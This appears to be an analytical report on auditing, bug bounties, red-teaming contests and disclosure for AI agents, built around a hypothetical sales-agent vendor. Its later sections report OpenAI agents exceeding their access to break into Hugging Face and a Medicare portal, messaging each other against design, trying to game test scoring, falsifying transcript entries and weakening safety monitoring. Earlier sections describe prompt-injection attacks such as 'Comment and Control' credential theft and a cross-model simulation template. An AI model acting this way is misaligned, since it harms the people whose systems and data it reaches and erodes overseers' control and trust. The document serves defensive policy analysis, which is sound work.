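AI has made it much cheaper to search smart contracts for flaws. Alongside SCONE-bench, its test of whether AI models can attack such contracts, Anthropic had two 2025 models scan 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. According to The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says*, the models found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total. ChainCatcher puts the average cost of a scan at $1.22 per contract. Scanning every contract once therefore costs about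 $3,500, or $1,740 per flaw found, slightly less than the $1,850 a thief could take, on average, by exploiting each flaw.

The cost has probably fallen since then. ChainCatcher reports that token costs, the price of running the models, were dropping by about 23% every two months. If that continued for a year and nothing else changed, the cost per flaw would fall to about $360. Thieves could then profit from attacking contracts that hold less money than an ordinary audit costs.

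A thief can scan thousands of contracts and needs only one flaw, but a client wants to find every serious flaw in its own code. The share of flaws that a scan finds therefore matters more to the client than the cost of finding each one. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2024) estimated that five older automated tools could have prevented only 8% of 127 major attacks. AI systems do far better. *AI Audit Benchmark Shows Major Gap in Smart Contract Security* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that a system from the security company Cecuro found 87.7% of the 120 severe flaws in EVMbench, a test developed by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm.

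The cheapest audits will probably lose customers to AI first. In 2025, the audit firm Zellic introduced an AI auditor called V12, which it aimed to make at least as good as the worst audit firms. Zellic still recommended human auditors for important code, though AI has improved a great deal since. Zealynx's estimate for a serious audit still starts at about $15,000, so cheap scans don't seem to have lowered prices across the market yet.

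With a fixed fee, the auditor may keep the saving. A firm could run an AI scan, cut its testers' hours and charge the same price, and the client would struggle to tell from the report. Marlow could run its own scan first and ask the firm to list separately what its testers found that the scan had missed.

### What an agent audit might leave out

Nobody has published a comparable count of losses from AI agents, so Beyer's shares can't predict how much of Marlow's risk lies outside its audit. But each main gap in smart contract audits has an equivalent for an agent.

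| Loss outside a code audit | Equivalent for Marlow's agent |
|---|---|
| Thieves stole keys from the exchange Poloniex and took $126 million | Someone steals the password or access token that the agent uses to read the customer database |
| Bybit's staff approved a disguised transaction | An employee approves an email without seeing that the agent has attached the customer list |
| Attackers used stolen cloud database credentials to take $200 million from Mixin Network | Someone breaks into the calendar company and plants instructions in its replies to the agent |

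Configuration can also be a weak point. According to the audit firm OpenZeppelin, the contracts of the protocol KelpDAO worked as written when thieves attacked it in 2026. OpenZeppelin attributes the apparent failure to how the protocol had set up its connection to outside infrastructure. Similarly, one of Marlow's customers could let the agent send email without approval, although the auditor tested it only with approval switched on.

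Credentials are harder to protect in an agent than in a smart contract. A thief normally has to steal a private key before using it. But an attacker who never sees the agent's password may get the agent to use its access to the customer database by planting instructions in an email. An audit that checks only how Marlow stores the password would miss this attack.

Marlow could cover many of these risks in its audit without permission to attack anyone else's servers. The auditor could replace the calendar tool with a copy it controls, have the copy return hostile instructions, and see what the agent does. It could also start one test with a working access token, as if a thief had stolen it, and count the customer records the token exposes.

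## What bug bounties and contests pay people to look for

Marlow could use a bug bounty to pay people to find flaws that its audit left out, such as an agent obeying hostile instructions in a calendar entry, but only if the bounty's rules cover those flaws. Several of the largest AI companies run their own bounties, and the rules show which flaws they will pay outsiders to find.

### The rules at four companies

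On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older bounty for ordinary security flaws. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Other harmful actions by an agent can qualify if the report shows plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds.

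Anthropic's policy, posted on HackerOne on May 7, 2026, covers the company's infrastructure and code and doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* gives the rules for the consumer version of its assistant, and its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, give the terms for all its bounties. Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. The details below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

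| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft (consumer Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including the coding agent Claude Code | Unauthorised changes to a victim's account or data, data leaks | Security flaws of at least moderate severity |
| Out of scope | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, harmful content, social engineering | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, prompt injection in itself | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the system's instructions, flaw types that Microsoft is already working to fix |
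| Proof required | For hijacks, an attack that works at least 50% of the time | A working demonstration and steps to reproduce it | For the top reward, a clear effect on security | Steps that work on the latest version and a demonstrated effect on security |
| Top reward | Not stated | Not stated | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion |
| Limits on publication | Not stated | Silence until Anthropic confirms in writing | Not stated | Silence until the repair, then 30 more days for details that would help attackers |

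Google's AI bounty program excludes prompt injection, but it seems to pay for the damage an injection does. According to *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door would qualify. Paying for damage gives hunters a reason to find out what an attacker could reach.

Microsoft's awards may steer bug hunters toward conventional flaws. A critical code injection flaw earns up to $30,000, while "inference manipulation", the category that sounds closest to prompt injection, pays at most $8,000. An injection that exposes data might instead count as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000. Awards also depend on the quality of the report, so the same critical code injection flaw earns $30,000 with a high-quality report and $10,000 with a poor one.

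Microsoft's terms also give hunters little power over when a bug is fixed. A hunter who sets a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty, and one who publishes too early may have to return the money.

### Flaws that earn little or nothing

If Marlow copied OpenAI's 50% rule, it would exclude some practical attacks. Suppose a hostile email hijacks Marlow's agent 5% of the time. An attacker who sent it to 1,000 companies that use the agent could expect about 50 successes. Sending 14 such emails to one company would give a 51% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. A hunter might argue that the 14 emails are a single attack that works more than half the time, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't make clear whether that would count.

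The rule spares a company's engineers from investigating failures they can't reproduce. But the announcement doesn't say how many attempts the company will make. If it makes ten, an attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

Marlow could instead make the reward proportional to the success rate, paying $10,000 for an attack that always works and $500 for one that works 5% of the time. Its engineers would need about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the less reliable attack succeed, but software could run those attempts overnight.

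Bug bounties also leave a gap for flaws that several vendors share. Microsoft asks hunters to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. A weakness in how an OpenAI model follows instructions might therefore earn nothing from either company until somebody turned it into a working attack on a particular product. Anthropic lets hunters report similar flaws to other companies, but it offers only a discretionary $100 for a flaw that a third party has to fix.

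A hunter who demonstrates the same kind of attack on several products has to collect from each vendor separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports one such case, in which Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500. These payments don't reward the more useful discovery that the weakness is common. Microsoft is a partial exception. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that the company will pay for flaws in other people's code if they affect its own products.

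Companies also decline to pay for weaknesses they already know about. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a broad fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompts for running commands. It still accepted reports of such attacks but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. Microsoft excludes whole categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Paying for more examples of a known problem would be wasteful, but users remain exposed until the fix arrives, and hunters have less reason to discover how bad the problem is. Anthropic at least named the problem in advance. A hunter who doesn't know which categories Microsoft is investigating could spend weeks on a flaw before learning that Microsoft won't pay for it.

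Finally, vendors exclude many flaws that depend on how a customer sets up the product. Anthropic doesn't count it as a flaw if Claude Code, in its automatic editing mode, changes a file that other software then runs. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a month-long bounty for the office version of Copilot, which works inside Outlook and Teams. The bounty was open only to participants in an invitation-only hacking event, and it excluded badly designed agents that users had built themselves. If Marlow had built its sales agent in Copilot, only Marlow could have rewarded hunters for finding its design mistakes.

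Other programmes pay for some of what these bounties leave out. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against safeguards on information about weapons of mass destruction. 0DIN's bounty, described in *Program Scope*, covers models and apps in general and pays $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails. That is a small reward for a weakness that might affect millions of users, though many such bypasses are easy to find.

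### Why a stolen customer list is hard to price

Smart contract bounties can be far larger because they scale with the money at risk. Immunefi advises protocols to offer 10% of the funds a critical flaw puts at risk, usually up to a maximum. In 2022, Wormhole paid $10 million through Immunefi for a single report. Immunefi sells bounty programmes, so it has an interest in persuading protocols that large rewards are worthwhile. Many protocols set a low maximum. Euler offered at most $1 million, about half a percent of the $197 million stolen from it.

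These bounties have to compete with theft, because someone who finds a flaw in a smart contract may be able to take the money within minutes. A reward of a few thousand dollars might not persuade a hunter with weak scruples to report it. A hunter who gets hold of Marlow's customer list would have to find a buyer before making any money, so Marlow can probably get honest reports for much less than the harm they prevent. The size of the reward is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a flaw is.

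The harm is hard to estimate. Anyone can look up how much money a smart contract holds, but the cost of a leaked customer list depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Suppose 500 companies use Marlow's agent and an attack works on 5% of them, so 25 lists leak. If each leak costs a company $2,000 in staff time and apologies, the total harm is $50,000. If competitors get the lists and each company loses $200,000 in sales, the harm is $5 million. A rule that sets the reward at 10% of the harm would pay $5,000 for the flaw in the first case and $500,000 for the same flaw in the second.

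Marlow's customers would bear most of that loss. If Marlow expected to lose only $100,000 in cancelled contracts, it would have little reason to offer a $500,000 bounty, even if it knew the total harm would be $5 million. Contracts that made Marlow pay for leaks would bring its own loss closer to the total harm.

### What payout figures say about hunters

Hunters appear to respond only weakly to higher rewards. Using data from HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes, Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng estimated in 2021 that a 10% higher bounty typically brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. The data cover ordinary software, from before AI tools made searching for flaws easier. The estimate also measures the number of reports, not their importance, so a large reward might still attract the few experts who can find a difficult flaw. But the estimate suggests that Marlow might gain more by widening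 its scope than by paying slightly more for the flaws it already covers.

Google buys bug reports, so it has a reason to publish totals that make its programme look generous to hunters. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts payouts for 2025 at over $17 million to more than 700 researchers, or roughly $24,000 each on average. Payouts varied widely between people and products. At an invited event for AI products in Tokyo, hunters earned more than $400,000 for just over 70 reports, about $5,700 per report. At a similar event for cloud products, hunters earned $1.6 million for 130 reports, about $12,300 per report.

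By October 2025, Google had paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek. If that includes the Tokyo event held that April, invited hunters earned most of the money in a few days, and the standing offer paid out very little. The invited hunters may have been better, or they may have concentrated on AI products because Google asked them to. Either way, a company that publishes a bounty can't assume that skilled people will spend much time on it.

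### The prompt injection contests

Contests have attracted far more attempts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where people compete to make AI agents misbehave. In spring 2025, it held a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors, and experts from the British and American institutes as judges. Contestants could try to mislead the agent directly, as its user, or indirectly, by hiding attacks in material the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results.

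A second contest, in late 2025, tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which the attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published totals.

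| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| AI models tested | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Prize money per success | Under $3 | $4.63 |

The contests used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so their similar success rates are more or less a coincidence. The low cost per success is more informative. In the second contest, 464 people made an average of 585 attempts each for a prize pool worth two of Google's top AI rewards. In the first contest, Gray Swan paid 161 of the thousands of participants and offered fast-tracked job interviews to the top ten, so prize money was not the only attraction.

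Attackers succeeded at least sometimes against every model in the second contest, but their success rates varied widely. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Against agents that, like Marlow's, used tools such as email or shopping services, they succeeded in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 2.5% against coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer, and a model's family seemed to matter more than its capability.

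Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those collected against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One general template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Vendors' separate bounties don't reward people for finding this kind of shared weakness.

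Some of the contest's successful attacks would probably miss OpenAI's 50% threshold. In the same test, many failed when the researchers repeated them on the models where they had first succeeded. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families, about the same share as on less robust models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These models are now well out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's latest models had already done so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests had little room left to show improvement. Gray Swan has kept adding new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, reports that Gray Swan repeated the indirect contest in early 2026 and again in April, June, July and August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty on finished agents, including the software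 around the model. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), published in October, reports on a new contest with $300,000 in prizes.

### What a contest measures

A contest counts failed attempts, which a bounty almost never does. If Marlow's bounty pays for three hijacks in a year, outsiders can't tell whether hunters tried 30 times or 30,000. The contest figures include the number of attempts on each model, so readers can calculate a success rate and compare models on the same tasks. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and shuffled their order, which made it harder to target a famous product.

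The choice of rate still affects the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%). A company whose agent reads thousands of messages a day might care about the rate per attempt, but one facing a patient attacker with a specific target should pay more attention to the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded.

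Large totals can also overstate how much a contest has discovered. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but an attack with one word changed still counted as a new entry. A different person was responsible for each of the four most widely applicable groups of attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

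Prizes influence how often participants repeat the same attack. In the first contest, Gray Swan had one prize category for the number of successful attacks and another for being first to beat a particular model at a particular task. Rewarding the number of successes encourages participants to reuse a trick that works, while rewarding the first success sends them to models and tasks that nobody has beaten yet. A sponsor that wants to learn about new weaknesses should put more of its money into prizes for being first.

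Success rates in contests don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants in the second contest could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to Marlow's sales inbox would have to guess much of this. But participants got only one turn with the agent, while a real attacker could adapt to its replies. A bounty on Marlow's working product would test the actual permissions and safeguards, though nobody would know how many attempts had failed.

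The contests are more independent than an audit one vendor buys, but AI companies still influence them. These companies helped fund the contests and design the scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the second contest's report. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists the same three companies as users of its products, which include software that blocks prompt injections. Gray Swan therefore benefits commercially if the public worries about these attacks, and may also want to keep its largest customers happy. However, it published a ranking that was unflattering to some sponsors. Each company received the successful attacks on its own models, the British and American institutes received everything, and the public received the test software and 95 attacks that had worked only on an open model.

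### Machine-written reports

AI has made it cheap to write a convincing bug report, even for a bug that doesn't exist. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and one in 200 earns a $1,000 bounty. Each report then brings in $5 on average, so it is profitable to send as many as possible. If checking each report takes $50 of an engineer's time, the vendor spends $10,000 on checking for every $1,000 bounty it pays.

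This problem ended one of the best-known open-source bounties. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had paid for reports since April 2019 and stopped on January 31, 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". LWN reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had tried milder remedies first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

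Removing the reward ends the profit from sending bad reports, but it also leaves honest hunters unpaid. Other companies have kept their bounties and made the rules stricter. Anthropic may close AI-written reports without payment if they are false or theoretical, and it requires hunters to check every flaw themselves. Microsoft's November 2026 terms allow it to suspend hunters who send many reports that no human has checked. These rules, along with GitHub's demand for working demonstrations and Cantina's deposits, shift some of the burden of checking from the vendor to the hunter.

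Genuine reports have become a burden as well. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions in 2026 because of what SecurityWeek describes as an influx of AI-assisted security research. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws that its own models had found in open-source projects and human reviewers had checked. It knew of repairs for only 629, about 12%. Paying for more discoveries does little for users if maintainers can't keep up with existing reports, so a sponsor might do better to pay for repairs.

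Google has cut individual rewards for many flaws in its Chrome browser, though it still pays up to $250,000 for a complete chain of attacks, and it has raised rewards for Android. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now prefers short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the flaw. Google still expects to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025. These changes would make sense if AI tools now find the easier flaws in large numbers, and only the hardest ones still need a large reward to attract an expert.

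A short demonstration is enough to prove a bug that crashes a browser every time, but proving that an agent fails once in twenty attempts takes a longer record. Gray Swan's contests avoid much of this difficulty because participants attack the agent on the organiser's own system. In the second contest, software checked in most scenarios whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI judge usually scored its final answer. The organisers could therefore process 67,634 entries without asking an engineer to reproduce each one. Marlow could do something similar by giving bounty hunters a test copy of its agent with invented customers, then recording every attempt and whether the customer list left the system.

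## What agent vendors disclose

Marlow can withhold from its customers most of what its auditors and bounty hunters find. The public record on well-known agents gives some idea of how much buyers can expect vendors to tell them.

### Public documents on 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. It covers general-purpose products that people can use without programming skills, such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, so a specialised sales agent like Marlow's would not qualify.

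The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in total. Seven of them divided the topics by expertise, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. They relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies, and ran no tests. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something didn't exist. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the agents.

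| What the developer had made public | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Results on tests of the agent's capabilities | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card (a report on tests and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented tests by a third party | 3 |

The researchers found no internal safety results for the other 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. That leaves four agents with some information about third-party testing but no documented test. One may be HubSpot's Breeze. An outside firm ran a penetration test on it, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. The number of agents with their own system card is also slightly uncertain, because the paper names four but one of its case studies mentions only two.

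Staufer and colleagues found no information for 17% of all entries and 56% of those on safety, evaluation and social impact, the category with the largest gaps. For agents sold to businesses, the group closest to Marlow's, the figure for this category was 66%.

A missing entry doesn't show that nobody tested the agent. Marlow has bought an audit, but a researcher would have to write "None found" if Marlow kept the report confidential and never mentioned the audit. Three documented tests would be consistent with only three vendors commissioning a test and all of them publishing it, or with all 30 commissioning one and a tenth of them publishing it. The summary on the AI Agent Index website, which still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026, does not make this distinction and states that 23 of the 30 agents "have no third-party testing".

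Marlow's customers can't tell a vendor that is hiding a bad audit from one that never bought an audit. In theory, buyers could treat silence as a bad sign if they knew that a result existed, which would push every vendor with a decent result to publish it.

Outsiders sometimes test agents whose vendors disclose no third-party testing. Staufer and colleagues found no third-party tests disclosed by Perplexity for its browser agent, Comet, but they cite a prompt injection flaw in Comet published by researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser. A rival has the skill to find such flaws and can publish them without permission, but it has little reason to publish a favourable result.

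### Comment and Control

Most of the 30 agents had a channel for reporting flaws, but users may never learn what was reported. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan described one such case, which he called "Comment and Control". Text that an outsider posted on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, could make an AI agent working there reveal passwords and access keys.

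Guan (2026) reports in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that the attack worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. Guan found it in Anthropic's product, then tested the others with two Johns Hopkins University researchers. The table combines his account with SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

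| Vendor and product | Bounty | Vendor's position | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical, but the product isn't designed to withstand prompt injection | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | $500 | A known limitation of the design | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

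Lyons (2026) writes in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid in November, and that GitHub paid in March 2026. None of the three vendors had issued a CVE or a security advisory when Guan published in mid-April, and none replied to Lyons's questions.

In its reply to Guan, Anthropic treats prompt injection as a limit that users should accept. It now warns them in its documentation to run the agent only on code changes from people they trust, but users who have already installed the product will see this warning only if they reread the documentation. Anthropic also rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as an ordinary limit of the design.

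GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan sent more evidence. If GitHub already knew about the problem, that may justify a small bounty, but it is no reason to keep the weakness from users, who don't have the same information.

The number of people at risk is unclear. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change from a separate copy of the code, so some projects were exposed only because they had relaxed that setting. Guan told Lyons he was certain that some users were still on vulnerable versions, but he gave no number. His account is not neutral, because researchers gain recognition from dramatic findings.

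The vendors' fixes were partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle against Anthropic's product, though he hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix. Google's agent kept the same tools. The vendors therefore couldn't have promised users in an advisory that updating would make them safe, but they could have told them to keep untrusted text away from the agent and remove any access key it didn't need.

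### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

The Next Web points out that without a CVE, many companies' software scanners won't flag the flaw, and without an advisory, security teams have no notice to track. This matters most to users who have pinned their software to an old version. They may have good reasons, such as avoiding unexpected changes, but they need someone to tell them when that version becomes dangerous.

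Organisations called CVE numbering authorities, many of them software vendors, assign the entries. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes a rule, in force since August 2024, that gives the authority with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign a CVE, and notes that this authority is often the product's supplier. Google and GitHub are both numbering authorities, so they had the first opportunity to assign CVEs for their own agents.

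Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, an authority should assign a CVE if a flaw could cause significant harm or requires other people to act. Comment and Control seems to meet both conditions. But "should" leaves the decision to the authority's judgement, and the rules describe the whole programme as voluntary.

If a vendor isn't a numbering authority and won't request a CVE, a researcher can ask MITRE, an American non-profit that acts as the authority of last resort. MITRE will accept the request if it considers the flaw new and valid. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, describes three flaws in Claude Code that received CVEs although Anthropic had closed two of the reports as informational. If the post is right, a flaw can receive a CVE even when the vendor doesn't consider the report important.

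Anthropic itself became a CVE numbering authority on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). It can now issue CVEs faster, but it is also the first to decide whether a flaw in its own agents gets one. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, then at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called for AI companies to be more closely involved in the CVE programme. Cerkovnik has since joined Anthropic as its head of vulnerability disclosure.

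Part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled when prompt injection counts as a flaw in a product. The CVE Board, which oversees the programme, has discussed its AI working group's draft guide on this question. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications built on AI models rather than in the models themselves. On that view, Marlow could not dismiss a leak from its sales agent as a weakness of the model it rents.

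### The CVEs that did appear

Two CVEs from June 2026 concern Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, but their official records describe different flaws from those in Comment and Control, so they are not a belated response to it.

The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) covers a flaw in the coding agent, not in the review product that Guan attacked. Claude Code trusted an outside website too broadly, so an attacker could use the site to extract data. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* credits a researcher called "novee" with the discovery. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) covers the Google product that Guan attacked, but the flaw is in how the software handled a settings file. Google credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Devansh Batham with reporting it.

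Prompt injection doesn't rule out a CVE. The Claude Code flaw got one even though an attacker had to plant text in the tool's working material to exploit it reliably. Severity doesn't explain the difference either. The Claude Code flaw scored 6.0 out of 10 under the current version of the standard scoring system and 9.1 under the previous version, according to Wiz, while Guan's finding against Anthropic scored 9.4.

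A likelier explanation is that both flaws could be fully fixed. Each CVE record names the version that fixes the problem, which is the information CVEs convey best. When a vendor has only a partial defence, a CVE would publicize a weakness that the vendor can't say it has fixed. Two examples can't show that vendors generally reserve CVEs for flaws they can fix, but such a practice would be perverse, because users most need a warning when an update won't protect them.

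Google has also published quickly. The security firm Pillar Security reported a related attack on April 16, the day after Guan's post, and Google released an advisory and a fix by April 24, according to Deeba's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. The advisory, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* (2026) reproduces, also announced tighter control over which tools the agent may use. The CVE did not appear until June 24, so a scanner relying only on the CVE catalogue would have missed the flaw for two months.

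### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

Vendors also decide what to reveal when their own agents cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During its own investigation, OpenAI brought in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The investigators published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

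Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, worked on the investigation as a METR contractor. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave METR free use of its models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. The terms gave OpenAI considerable influence in other ways:

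| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | June 26 to July 13, as OpenAI defined it |
| Questions | Seven, six of them similar to ones METR had proposed earlier and one that OpenAI added |
| Excluded | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
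| No access | The main model involved, and direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

The chosen dates left out related events. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. Readers therefore couldn't learn from an accurate answer to the seven questions whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. Marlow was likewise able to limit the scope of its audit when it left out the calendar tool.

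More access improved the work. The original plan was for two days on site, and Wijk and colleagues at first had only about 285 transcripts, roughly a fifth of the final number. After they objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. The extra visits led to substantial revisions. But it was OpenAI that chose to extend the investigation, and another company might have let the first version stand.

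To guard against misleading cuts, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. A reader who trusts METR can infer that the cuts probably didn't distort the findings, but still can't see what is missing. Marlow could accept a similar clause in its audit contract, which would let the auditor say whether a public summary leaves out anything serious.

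METR had no fee at stake, but it depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. In the earlier condition for honest reporting, V was the value of a client's future business. Future access plays much the same role for METR, so it still faces pressure without a fee.

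The investigation would also earn a modest grade for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scales. OpenAI controlled the logs, which limits the evidence grade, and therefore the overall grade, to 1 out of 3. About 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that the agents had falsified. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered some of the agents they were investigating. They checked samples by hand and warned that the model had made errors that took them some time to notice.

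OpenAI published its own account the same day (Forlini, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR's investigators hadn't seen the report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope, so their work shouldn't count as an endorsement of what OpenAI wrote about its safeguards.

### Incidents without a public victim

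OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face break-in secret, because Hugging Face had its own records and published its own timeline. OpenAI had more control over the news when an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the Australian publication Information Age, reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

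Even after a minor breach, the victim needs to find out which records the intruder saw and whether anyone else could get in the same way. The Australian government couldn't start that work for about three months. The argument that publicity helps attackers is weak here, since OpenAI could have told the government privately.

By October 16, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation for them. Few vendors have published anything comparable. A vendor that looks harder for misbehaviour and reports it will seem to have worse agents. But OpenAI's total can't be used to compare it with a vendor that has published no cases, because outsiders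 can't tell how many cases OpenAI examined or why it chose these.

### When silence protects users

Publishing a flaw can help attackers as well as users. If Anthropic had described Comment and Control in November 2025, attackers might have tried the same idea on GitHub's agent, and GitHub didn't resolve its report until March. The case for delay is even stronger for open-source software, where volunteers may take months to fix a flaw. If Anthropic had published all the unfixed flaws it had reported to such projects, attackers would have had a long list of targets.

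Users can often protect themselves before a repair exists, however. Suppose a flaw exposes all 500 of Marlow's customers and Marlow has no fix. Let p be the chance of an attack if Marlow stays silent, and q the chance if it warns customers without giving technical details. If a share a of customers protect themselves after the warning, for example by switching off automatic replies, the warning reduces the expected harm when

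q(1 − a) < p

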